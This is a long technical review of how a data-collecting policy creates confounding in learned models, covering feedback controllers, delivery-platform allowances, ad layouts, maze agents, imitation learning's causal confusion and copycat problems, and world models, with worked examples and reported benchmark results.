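At any given height, one more unit of force raises the ball by one unit. But the controller pushes harder when the ball is further below the line, so in the records more force goes with a lower ball. At a height of 47.5, the controller applies a force of 1, and the next height is 48.5. At 32.5, it applies a force of 2, and the next height is 34.5. The controller's rule makes the height y equal to 62.5 − 15a, where a is the force, so the next height in the data is y + a, or 62.5 − 14a.

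The problem is a lack of overlap, because the force hardly varies at any given height y. Height is not a hidden confounder, since the model receives it as an input.

Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on these records, then held the height fixed and varied the force. The network predicted that more force would lower the ball. In the version published in 2023, they point out that this error misleads even a planner looking only one step ahead. To raise the ball, it would reduce the force. Researchers had mostly blamed the poor results of planning with learned models on a different problem, small errors that build up over long simulations.

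### Many models fit the same records

The following formula describes a whole family of models, one for each value of k:

next height = y + a + k × (62.5 − y − 15a)

Whenever the controller follows its rule exactly, the part in brackets is zero. Every value of k then gives the same predictions on the data, but the models disagree about what force does at a fixed height:

| k | Next height | Effect of one unit of force |
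|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | y + a | +1 |
| 0.1 | 6.25 + 0.9y − 0.5a | −0.5 |
| 0.53 | 33.3 + 0.47y − 7a | −7 |
| 1 | 62.5 − 14a | −14 |

The effect is 1 − 15k, so any k above 1/15 reverses its sign. If someone moved the target line to 75, the next height would be 75 − 14a, and the model in the last row would be wrong by 12.5 at every step.

The choice between these models can depend on the training method. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) warns that regularisation, which discourages large coefficients to prevent overfitting, can introduce a kind of confounding when actions and contexts are strongly correlated. For the ball, a weak penalty on squared coefficients, applied after putting height and force on the same scale, splits the credit equally between them and gives the model with k = 0.53, in which a unit of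 force lowers the ball by 7.

Chen and colleagues' controller adds a little noise to its force, which in principle makes it possible to tell the models apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the force and 2 in the next height, the average squared error of the model with k = 0.1 is only 0.14% higher than the true model's. Estimating the effect of force with a standard error of 0.25 would take about 25,600 records with a linear model, compared with 64 if a coin flip set the force to 0 or 2.

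Control engineers have long studied this problem, which they call closed-loop identification. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that engineers often have to collect data with the controller running because disconnecting it would be impossible or too expensive, as on a drone. Feedback can also make the controller's actions correlate with measurement noise. This further difficulty doesn't arise in the ball example because the controller there receives the true height.

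Engee's *Closed-loop identification*, a software tutorial, shows that with a simple controller and no outside disturbance, the effect of the system's state cannot be separated from that of the action using the data. Adding an outside signal solves the problem. For the ball, an engineer could switch the target line between 62.5 and 77.5. At a height of 47.5, the force would then be either 1 or 2 and the next height 48.5 or 49.5, showing that the extra unit of force raises the next height by 1.

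Ordinary fitting can give correct estimates even when the data come from a feedback loop, as Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström showed for a number of cases in *Identification of processes in closed loop* (1977). Its accuracy depends on how much the action varies for reasons unrelated to the state.

### How much random variation is enough

Chen and colleagues measured this with nine versions of the problem. They added a random disturbance between −e and e to the controller's force in a chosen share of steps. They then scored each model's predictions across the whole range of forces, including ones the controller would not have used. Lower scores are better. The third column gives a rough estimate of how many records a linear model would need for a standard error of 0.25.

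| Largest disturbance (e) | Share of steps disturbed | Records needed | Ordinary fitting | Propensity weighting | GALILEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 190 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 20% | 960 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 3,800 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 4,800 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 24,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 77,000 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 96,000 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
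| 0.05 | 20% | 380,000 | 33.5 | 20.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.5 million | 37.5 | 32.0 | 6.2 |

Ordinary fitting works well when the disturbances are large or frequent, but its error rises steeply as they become small and rare. Inverse propensity weighting still works with smaller and rarer disturbances, but it fails when they are at most 0.05 and affect 20% of steps or fewer. At that size, almost all the alternatives to GALILEO, Chen and colleagues' method, produced response curves that sloped the wrong way. GALILEO's curves had the right direction in all nine tests.

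Weighting fails because it can only change the influence of existing records. With disturbances of at most 0.05, the ball at a height of 47.5 always receives a force between 0.95 and 1.05, so no record shows what happens at that height with a force of 0 or 3. Across the recorded range, the average next height changes by only 0.1, which is much smaller than the random variation of 2.

Weighting is also less safe than its average scores suggest. When disturbances of up to 0.05 affected every step, its average error was 5.0, but its error for the worst choice of force was 22.7, compared with 4.1 for GALILEO. A planner could easily pick a force whose effect the model predicts badly.

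Weighting can also perform poorly when analysts must estimate the propensities. Chen and colleagues ran a second set of tests with genetic data from tumours and simulated responses to different treatment doses. In one test where the simulated doctor had only a mild preference for the best dose, weighting had an error of 6.57, compared with 0.38 for ordinary fitting. They suspect this happened because the weighting method assumed a different type of probability distribution from the one the doses followed.

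### Training against the worst policy

A weighted model suits only one new policy, but a planner compares many, and nobody knows in advance which ones. GALILEO therefore aims for the model M whose error is smallest under the policy β that makes it look worst:

minimise over M: the largest value, over all β, of [error of M on the data that β would produce]

Nobody can run every β in the real environment, so the method estimates the worst case from existing records. Without a penalty, the worst policy would concentrate entirely on the single worst prediction. Chen and colleagues penalize such concentration, and the ideal worst case then weights each combination of situation and action by how far the model's prediction is from the truth, plus how random the outcome is.

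The distance from the truth is unknown, so GALILEO estimates it by comparing real records with simulated ones:

1. It fits a model of the behaviour policy by imitation.
2. It runs the imitated policy inside the current environment model to produce simulated records.
3. It trains two classifiers, called discriminators, to tell real records from simulated ones. One receives the situation, the action and what happened next, while the other receives only the situation and the action.
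4. It compares the two discriminators' scores. The difference indicates how realistic the predicted outcome is, separately from how realistic the situation and action are.
5. It adjusts the environment model to produce more of the outcomes that pass as real. It also refits the model to the real records, giving more weight to those where the model's simulations are unrealistic or the outcome is very random.
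6. It returns to step 2 with the improved model.

On one of the ball-like tests, Chen and colleagues replaced the second discriminator with an average of the first one's scores and saw almost no difference. However, leaving out the reweighted refitting to real records in step 5 made the predictions less reliable.

### What the method adds to the data

Reweighting alone cannot distinguish between the models of the ball if every record follows the controller's rule exactly. Chen and colleagues describe the method as exploiting subtle errors in even the rarest records, but such errors can exist only if the records contain some variation. Their theory assumes overlap, meaning that every action has some chance of being taken in every situation, and they acknowledge that real data may not meet this assumption.

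The program deals with this by forcing the imitated policy to be at least slightly random and adding noise to the discriminators' inputs. The simulations then contain actions a little outside the controller's usual range, where the candidate models make different predictions.

Suppose the imitated policy applies a force of 1.05 at a height of 47.5, instead of the usual 1. The true model predicts a next height of 48.55, while the model with k = 1 predicts 47.8. The real records nearby average 48.5. A gap of 0.7 is hard to notice in a single step, but over a simulated run the ball moves up and down more in the wrong model than in reality. In these tests, GALILEO scores runs of 50 steps, not just single predictions. Accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues removed the added noise or scored only single steps.

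This suggests that GALILEO favours models in which a slightly unusual action still has a realistic result. That preference works for the ball because the true effect of force is small and the false one is fourteen times as large. But it is an assumption about the world, not something learned from the records. If the next height really were 62.5 − 14a, a perfectly regular controller would leave the same records, and GALILEO would learn the same model from them, so the model would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

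### Where GALILEO falls short

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on three simulated robots. They trained each model on data from a policy that performed about a third as well as an expert, and then measured the model's prediction error on data from the expert.

| Task | Ordinary fitting, training data | Ordinary fitting, expert data | GALILEO, training data | GALILEO, expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
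| HalfCheetah | 0.40 | 3.31 | 0.38 | 2.29 |
| Walker2d | 0.47 | 1.83 | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| Hopper | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

GALILEO had the lower error on expert data in every task, but that error was still at least three times its error on the training data. Training error was again a poor guide to error on expert data. On HalfCheetah, SCIGAN, an earlier method that also uses a discriminator, had the lowest error on the training data, 0.31, and the highest on the expert data, 3.81.

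The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the learned models, without the usual restrictions that keep a policy close to the data. Over the standard 1,000 steps, errors built up so much that no model produced a reasonable policy. Over 40 steps, the Hopper policy trained in GALILEO's model scored 53.5, compared with 4.6 for one trained in an ordinarily fitted model and 71.0 for one trained in the real simulator.

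On HalfCheetah, every method failed. GALILEO's policy scored −14.2 over 40 steps, slightly worse than the −13.2 for ordinary fitting and −11.3 for weighting. A score of 49.1 was possible. The simulated animal stood still or ran backwards. Chen and colleagues could not explain why and suspect that the task has another, unknown problem.

The correction can also reduce accuracy when there is little to correct. In one of the tumour tests with only a mild preference for the best dose, GALILEO's error was 1.46, compared with 0.81 for ordinary fitting. With stronger preferences and the same type of response, GALILEO's error was 0.85 or less, while ordinary fitting's was above 3.5.

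### Allowances that seemed to drive couriers away

The ball was a simplified version of a problem on a large food-delivery platform. At busy times such as lunch, customers place more orders than the couriers can handle promptly. The platform therefore adds an allowance to the pay for each order in certain hours. A delivery that normally pays $2 might pay $2.50 between 10 and 11 a.m. The daily budget is fixed, so the platform has to decide which hours should get the money.

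For years, staff had raised the allowances when couriers were scarce and lowered them when couriers were plentiful. This is the same rule the controller followed, with the number of couriers in place of the ball's height and allowances in place of force. In the records, high allowances went with few completed orders.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict how many orders each courier would take. Its inputs included the courier's allowance and recent orders, the orders currently waiting, the weather, the city and the time of day. The model fitted the records well, but in almost all of the six cities it predicted that higher allowances would reduce the supply of deliveries, so a planner using it would have cancelled every allowance.

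The true curve is unknown here, unlike in the ball example. The researchers rejected the ordinary model because paying couriers more should not make them take fewer orders. GALILEO's predictions rose with the allowance in all six cities, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the size of the effect is right. The method also assumes that the model receives everything relevant that staff reacted to. If staff raised allowances for a local festival missing from the data, the festival would be a confounder, which GALILEO is not designed to correct.

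### From trial data to six live tests

For a better check, the platform ran a randomised trial of allowances in one of the cities. Chen and colleagues sorted the trial records by the effect each model predicted, from largest to smallest, then worked down the list and added up the effects the trial had found. If a model ranks cases well, the total rises faster than it would in a random order. GALILEO passed this test and the ordinary model failed. The test shows whether a model can identify where allowances work best, which is what a planner with a fixed budget most needs, but it doesn't show whether the predicted number of extra deliveries is accurate.

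The researchers then used GALILEO's model to search for a better way to spend the budget and tested what they found in all six cities. They split each city at random into two parts, one with the new allowances and one where staff kept their existing policy. They measured the share of orders that a courier accepted within five minutes, for 10 days before the new allowances started and 14 days afterwards, then subtracted the change in the staff-run part from the change in the other.

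| City | Gain in orders accepted within five minutes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A | 1.63 |
| B | 0.79 |
| C | 0.27 |
| D | 0.20 |
| E | 0.14 |
| F | 0.41 |

The largest gain is about 16 more promptly accepted orders per 1,000, and the smallest is one or two. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, although all six are positive. Couriers who could work in both parts of a city might also have moved towards the better-paid orders, which would exaggerate the difference.

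The live tests show that GALILEO's model was at least usable for planning in practice, which the ordinary model would not have been. They can't show that the adversarial training was necessary, because they compared the new policy with the staff's decisions rather than with a policy from another corrected model. A platform that can run a randomised trial could also train a model directly on the trial data.

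### A correction tested on live advertising

Gilotte and colleagues provide more direct evidence from the advertising company Criteo, where a program chooses the layout of banner ads. The chance of a click can vary a hundredfold with the user and the website, but a good layout usually less than doubles it compared with an average one. A model can therefore predict clicks very accurately while learning little about layouts.

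Their method, Counterfactual Sample Identification, keeps only the ads that people clicked. For each one, it draws a substitute layout using the old policy's probabilities for the same situation. It then trains a model to distinguish the layout that got the click from the substitute. Each situation appears once with the real layout and once with a substitute, so the model can't use the situation alone to identify which layout got the click.

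The method can rank actions correctly even when the model doesn't receive the context, as the example of hard and easy cases shows. Of the 650 successes, 270 were treated and 380 untreated. Substitutes drawn with the original propensities would include 245 × 0.9 + 405 × 0.1 = 261 treated cases and 389 untreated ones. Treatment is more common among the real actions than among the substitutes, so the model ranks it above no treatment, whereas an ordinary model without the context ranks it below.

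Criteo wanted to use fewer facts about users for privacy reasons. In live tests with the reduced set of facts, an ordinary click model got 92% to 95% as many clicks as the existing system, while the new method got 98% to 99%. Since both models had the same information, most of the ordinary model's loss came from confounding rather than from knowing less about users. With all the facts, the new method beat the existing system by 0.4% to 0.5%.

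The method works only if the old policy varied its choices and its probabilities are known. Criteo's system picks a layout completely at random 5% of the time. If the old policy had always chosen the same layout in a given situation, every substitute would match the real layout and the model would have nothing to learn.

### Asking an easier question or switching the action off

When a policy rarely varies its actions, another option is to compare broader groups of actions. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) does this for actions such as headlines, which are almost never repeated exactly. Its program sorts past texts into a few groups that help predict the outcome and appear in similar contexts. The program learns which group works best in each context, then has the original system write texts until one falls into that group.

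On a headline test with simulated reader responses, this improved the outcome by 0.048 over the original system. Without the terms that encourage overlap, the improvement was 0.006. On a second text benchmark, leaving those terms out gave a slightly higher average but more varied results. The program has not been tested on real readers, and it can't find the best text within a group.

*IADD-TR* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how an agent collects data. It starts from an example much like the ball, in which a car accelerates at the start of a journey and brakes near its destination, so a model may associate braking with being further along the road. The agent replaces its chosen action with no action in 10% of steps. From these steps, the model learns how the environment changes by itself, so that it can separate this from the effect of acting.

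The same idea would reduce the number of records needed for the ball. If the controller normally applied a force of about 1 and switched it off at random in 10% of steps, a linear model would need roughly 700 records to reach a standard error of 0.25, instead of 25,600.

In a small simulation, Liang and colleagues increased the share of no-action steps from 0 to 40%. The correlation between the estimated and true immediate effects of the action rose from 0.35 to 0.97, while the error in predicting the next state hardly changed. These results come from a single training run. On five simulated robots, the full method learned faster or earned more than a standard model-based method on most tasks. However, it also changed how the agent estimates the value of its actions, so only part of that gain comes from the better model.

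## Maze agents and imitators that rely on correlations created by a policy

A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, chooses the actions in its own training data. As it improves, it settles into a routine, which can create correlations that did not exist while the agent was exploring. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a small maze in which an agent comes to depend on such a correlation.

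In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The right goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the colour all the way. Its input includes its recent observations, so it can do this.

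A trained agent goes up if the signal is green and down if it is purple, so it takes a different path to each goal. After the first step, it is on the upper path only if the signal was green. It can then tell from its location which goal gives the reward, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

The test version of the maze has a patch of ice in the middle, which slides the agent from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. An agent that remembers the signal can still go to the right goal, but an agent that relies on its location goes to the wrong goal. Although the ice is new, an agent in the original maze could have taken the same route by switching paths at that point.

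### Observing a location and setting it

Suppose the two signals are equally common, and leave out the cost of each step. Under the trained policy, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal:

E(reward | at the green goal) = 1

If someone put the agent at the green goal whatever the signal had been, the average would be different:

E(reward | do(at the green goal)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

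If the agent moved at random, it would reach the green goal equally often after either signal. Its location would be independent of the signal, and both averages would be 0.

Suau and colleagues define policy confounding in terms of the agent's state representation, which is the part of the available information that the agent keeps and uses. The policy confounds the representation if, for some situation and action, observing the retained variables leads to a different prediction of the reward or of what happens next than setting them does. Setting them means allowing for every possible situation that shares those values, including situations the policy never visits. The researchers prove that if an agent needs less information under its own policy than the full task requires, its policy has confounded the smaller representation.

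The trained maze agent never takes the upper path after a purple signal. This lack of overlap means its data cannot separate the effect of location from the effect of the signal. The agent then discards the signal, so it is missing context that it was originally given.

A routine can also make useless information look useful. If an agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can infer its position from the time and needs no other information to choose its actions. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which game-playing agents relied on the game timer or background clouds, which are nuisance variables that correlate with the agent's progress.

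### How the habit forms during training

The researchers tested the idea in the Frozen T-Maze and two other grid worlds:

| Maze | What a trained agent can ignore | Change in the test version |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the signal | Ice moves the agent to the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has picked up the key | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Which row it is in | A diversion sends the agent to the bottom row |

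Diversion shows that the problem doesn't depend on memory. The agent sees its row at every step, but its usual route never leaves the top row, so it can learn to ignore which row it is in.

The experiments compared two standard learning methods, PPO and DQN, averaging over 10 random seeds. PPO learns only from data its current policy has just produced. DQN learns from samples of past steps stored in a replay buffer, so its training data come from a mixture of old and new policies.

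In all three mazes, PPO's reward in the test version first rose and then fell once the agent had committed to one route, while its reward in the training version stayed high. DQN, with 100,000 stored steps, kept performing optimally in both versions long after it had found the best route.

To check that PPO was ignoring the signal, the researchers gave its network the same history twice, with the colour swapped the second time, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the goals at the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, while the effect at the starting point had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal for its first move and ignore it afterwards.

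### Old data and random actions

DQN's advantage depended on how much old data it kept. It reduced its share of random actions from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 100,000 steps still contains all of that exploration at step 100,000, but a buffer of 10,000 has lost it by step 30,000. With the smaller buffer, DQN's reward on the ice also declined. PPO used an even shorter window, collecting 128 steps at a time, or about 16 trips through the maze by the shortest route.

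Continued random actions helped both methods. DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO's reward on the ice no longer declined when random actions replaced its chosen ones 20% of the time.

Random actions help because they make an agent lose reward if it forgets the signal. If chance puts the agent on the wrong path in a tenth of its trips, ignoring the signal will earn it −1 instead of 1 on those trips. That is an average loss of 0.2 per trip, equal to the penalty for two wasted steps. The true loss is a little smaller because crossing back to the right path takes a few steps. If the agent never strays, forgetting the signal doesn't reduce its reward, so training doesn't push it to keep the memory.

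Noise also worked in Diversion, but it was not enough in Key2Door, probably because the agent always begins training near the key. A few random steps rarely take it to the far end of the corridor without the key. Randomness helps only if it produces the missing combinations. If it doesn't, a developer may have to create them directly, for example by varying where the agent starts.

Adding more and more noise doesn't solve the problem either, because noise can be dangerous outside a simulator and too much of it changes which route is best. Suau and colleagues don't claim a complete remedy. They tested only small grid worlds and leave open how often policy confounding occurs in realistic settings.

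### Imitators that predict the expert from the wrong cue

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict an expert's action from observations. Here the outcome is the expert's action, and a nuisance variable correlates with that action without influencing it. The expert's policy creates many such correlations because each action affects what the imitator observes next.

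*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is a result of braking. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well but drives badly, because the light stays off until the model brakes. A model trained with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the view of the road, including pedestrians, so it drives better despite having less information.

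The car is only an illustration, but there are measurements of the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two models had the same architecture, but only one received a history of the car's positions:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
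| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The model with the history predicted the demonstrations better but did worse on every driving measure, although collision counts varied a lot between runs.

In a controlled test, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five tasks. These included Hopper, the one-legged robot, and three Atari games, where the action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The imitators given this number needed many more demonstrations to do as well as imitators without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points.

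Their remedy starts by training a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs, using a random mask to hide some of them at each step. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible masks, or 16,384 for the 14 inputs in Hopper. The demonstrations alone may not reveal which mask leaves only the inputs that determine the expert's actions. To find it, the researchers either run the policy with different masks and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the masked policies disagree most.

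In Hopper and MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the search by trial runs found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked in both tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the imitator has reached. To reach a similar reward, DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, trial runs helped but expert answers did not.

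The method works best if each input describes one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, so that the previous action was spread across all of them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. For the games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat.

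### Copying the last action

A driver waiting at a red light brakes in every video frame until the light turns green, then accelerates. Over 200 frames with one change of light, a model that repeats the driver's previous action predicts 198 of 199 actions correctly, but if it has to drive the car itself from a standstill, it keeps braking and never moves.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are similar and the imitator can infer the previous action from its observations. Two successive camera frames are often enough to infer it. Withholding past observations would remove the cue, but it would also hide useful information such as the speed of other cars.

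Researchers looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. The expert had full information, while the imitator saw only the joint positions in the last two frames. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions. In every task, the imitator was more predictable than the expert. The network's error on the imitator was about an eighth of its error on the expert in Hopper and a third in HalfCheetah, where some imitators never started to run.

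Wen and colleagues' remedy uses a second network as an adversary. The imitator turns its observations into a set of features, and the adversary learns to predict the previous action from them. Training penalises the imitator when the adversary succeeds. But the previous action often resembles the correct next one, so removing all information about it would remove useful information too. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the imitator is penalised only for information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. A further penalty limits the total information in the features.

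The rewards below are averages over five training runs.

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
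| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |

The remedy improved on plain imitation in every task without further access to the expert or the simulator. Imitators given two frames still beat those given one in five of the six tasks, so copying limited the benefit of a longer history but did not remove it. Wen and colleagues also report that the remedy brought no significant improvement when the input was images, which most robots and cars use.

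In Hopper, the imitator trained with the adversary alone had about ten times the plain imitator's error in predicting the expert's next action, yet it got a higher reward, 683 compared with 293.

### Confounding or feedback

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes the causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder, but Spencer and colleagues reply that the imitator in de Haan's experiments has access to all the relevant variables. They argue that behavioural cloning would learn the right policy if it had unlimited demonstrations covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent the expert. On this view, the failures come from too little data or too limited a model, and feedback then makes them worse.

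The feedback works through covariate shift, a difference between a model's inputs in training and in use. Suppose an imitator makes one mistake per 1,000 steps on the expert's data, and a task lasts 100 steps. It has about a 10% chance of making a mistake during the task, and a single mistake can lead to situations the expert never demonstrated, where the imitator may go wrong for the rest of the run. The worst case is about 0.1 × 100 = 10 mistakes per run. If the imitator could always recover at once, the average would be only 0.1. In general, with T steps and an error rate of ε, the worst case grows with T²ε and the immediate-recovery case with Tε.

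In the simplest case of this loop, a car brakes by mistake. Its last action is now "brake", which makes the model much more likely to brake again.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish imitation problems by what fixes them. If the model can represent the expert exactly, more data is enough. If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the situations the imitator reaches, someone has to ask the expert again, as DAgger does. Between these extremes, the expert visits every relevant situation at least occasionally, and a simulator is enough. Running the imitator in the simulator shows how often it reaches each situation, so training can give more weight to demonstrations from situations the imitator visits more often than the expert did. This resembles inverse propensity weighting and depends on a similar kind of overlap.

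They also question the evidence from common benchmarks. On seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, carefully trained behavioural cloning scored about as well as the expert in nearly every case. In HalfCheetah, it averaged 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. They say that better optimisation and different models also improved the weak cloning results reported by de Haan and colleagues. But these tasks were too easy to give much evidence that their own weighting method helps.

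Neither side's account covers every case. De Haan and colleagues found that some imitators caught up when given enough demonstrations, which fits Spencer and colleagues' explanation. But Spencer and colleagues accept that an imitator would fail even with unlimited data if the expert acted on something the imitator can't see. In practice, it therefore matters whether the imitator is missing context or only lacks overlap.

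Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) connect the two explanations in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In the problems they study, the expert knows a context that stays fixed throughout an episode, and the imitator has to infer it from the history. The missing context is a confounder, and it causes covariate shift when the imitator is used. An imitator trained only on recordings is prone to the self-delusion of the prize-or-frog problem and may keep repeating its early guesses.

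They tested this with a version of HalfCheetah in which the robot has to run at a speed drawn at random for each episode. The expert knows the target speed, but the imitator is told only whether it is running too fast or too slowly. Adding a history of five steps, which should help the imitator work out the target, lowered the reward of behavioural cloning. DAgger's reward did not fall sharply, and its predictions of the expert's actions eventually became more accurate. The same happened in a version of Ant. Both methods received the same history, so the harm came from learning only on the expert's recordings, although there were only four runs of each method.

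Swamy and colleagues conclude that imitators need practice in the environment to avoid this problem reliably. They doubt that remedies based only on recordings, including Wen and colleagues' remedy, can offer strong guarantees. They also doubt that the success of these remedies in simulation will necessarily carry over to real machines.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

The problem persists, and researchers still disagree about what to call it. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They list recent general-purpose robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint or pay little attention to spoken or written instructions. Each example has had its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for the others. The general remedy, asking the expert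 again, is expensive. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts distribution shift and compounding errors among the problems that undermine robots in use. His responses include monitors that detect a failure as it develops and a method that traces a robot's successes and failures back to particular demonstrations.

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also applied de Haan and colleagues' idea of masking inputs to a newer model, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of actions at once. In their simulation, a two-armed robot passed a red cube from one hand to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration, and the researchers removed them for the test.

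| Method | Success without the six cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, trained with varied extra cubes | 34% to 91% |
| ACT with a random mask | 48% |
| ACT with the best mask found | 82% |

With the six cubes in place, plain ACT succeeded 89% of the time and the masked version 96%. Varying the number, colour and position of the extra cubes in training worked better than masking when many of the training scenes had few cubes, but much less well when they always had six. Searching for a mask needs no new demonstrations, but it does need scored trial runs. A random mask provided a large part of the gain, so some of the benefit may come from training the robot to cope with missing information.

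Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the failure of plain ACT as causal confusion. However, the six cubes never moved or changed colour between demonstrations, so they could not have indicated what the expert would do next. The result shows that a small change of scene can make an imitator fail, but it is weaker evidence about correlations that an expert's policy creates.

Guo and colleagues' own case is closer to the copycat problem. They leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to correct it. When a human operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model would have taken. Giving the small network the large model's action as an input is harmful, although it seems a natural choice.

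Suppose the large model outputs a 10 mm move of the gripper to the right, and the operator moves it 7 mm instead. The correction is −3 mm. A small network that receives the large model's action as input can fit this correction by learning to output 7 mm minus that action. When its output is added to the large model's action, the robot moves 7 mm regardless of how good the large model's action was. The small network then determines the whole movement, although it has learned from only a few corrections. Guo and colleagues therefore withhold the large model's action from the small network and provide only the size of the step.

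They tested the choice in a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% |
| With corrections, intended action withheld | 95.0% |
| With corrections, intended action provided | 40.0% |

With the extra input, the corrections made the robot perform worse. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. This comparison used a small number of trials, all in simulation. On a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, while retraining the large model on the same amount of human work raised it to 20.0%. That test supports the method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of withholding the input.

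Guo and colleagues prove that training a correcting network that receives the intended action is exactly the same learning problem as training one to imitate the operator from scratch. The proof holds for any amount of data, and they present the result as a form of causal confusion that no amount of data can remove. But the theorem doesn't show that imitation from scratch must fail. They say it fails in this case because a small network can't learn a whole task from a few corrections, which is close to the explanation Spencer and colleagues gave in 2021.

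## World models trained on expert demonstrations

A world model trained on expert demonstrations may learn to ignore the action, because the expert almost always does the same thing in a given situation. It will then predict the outcome of the expert's usual action even when given a different one.

Nam and colleagues illustrate this with Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Experts who are far from the block nearly always move towards it. In a second task, Avoid-T, the agent has to reach one of four corners without touching the block, which takes only ordinary movement across a flat surface. But a planner using LeWorldModel, a world model trained on images from Push-T, succeeded 85% of the time on Push-T and 27% of the time on Avoid-T.

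### How the action drops out of the prediction

Write s for the current situation, s′ for the next one, T(s′ | s, a) for the true probability of reaching s′ after action a, and π(a | s) for the expert's propensity. On average, the demonstrations show:

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

This is what happens next when the expert is in charge. The left side contains no action, because the sum averages over the expert's choices. A model T̂ that receives both the situation and the action can still end up approximating it:

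T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s)

If the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, a model that ignores the action can still predict every demonstration correctly. But it must be wrong about some actions the expert didn't take, because it predicts the same result for actions that have different results.

Suppose the agent stands on a line at position x, with the block far to its right. It can move one unit left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and the expert always moves right. Every model in this family fits the records perfectly:

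next position = x + (1 − k) × a + k

The model is correct when k = 0 and ignores the action when k = 1. If the agent starts at 50 and moves left for ten steps, it reaches 40, but the model predicts 50 when k = 0.5 and 60 when k = 1. The records of the ball and its controller also didn't determine the action's effect, but the fitted effect changed sign there, while here it shrinks towards zero.

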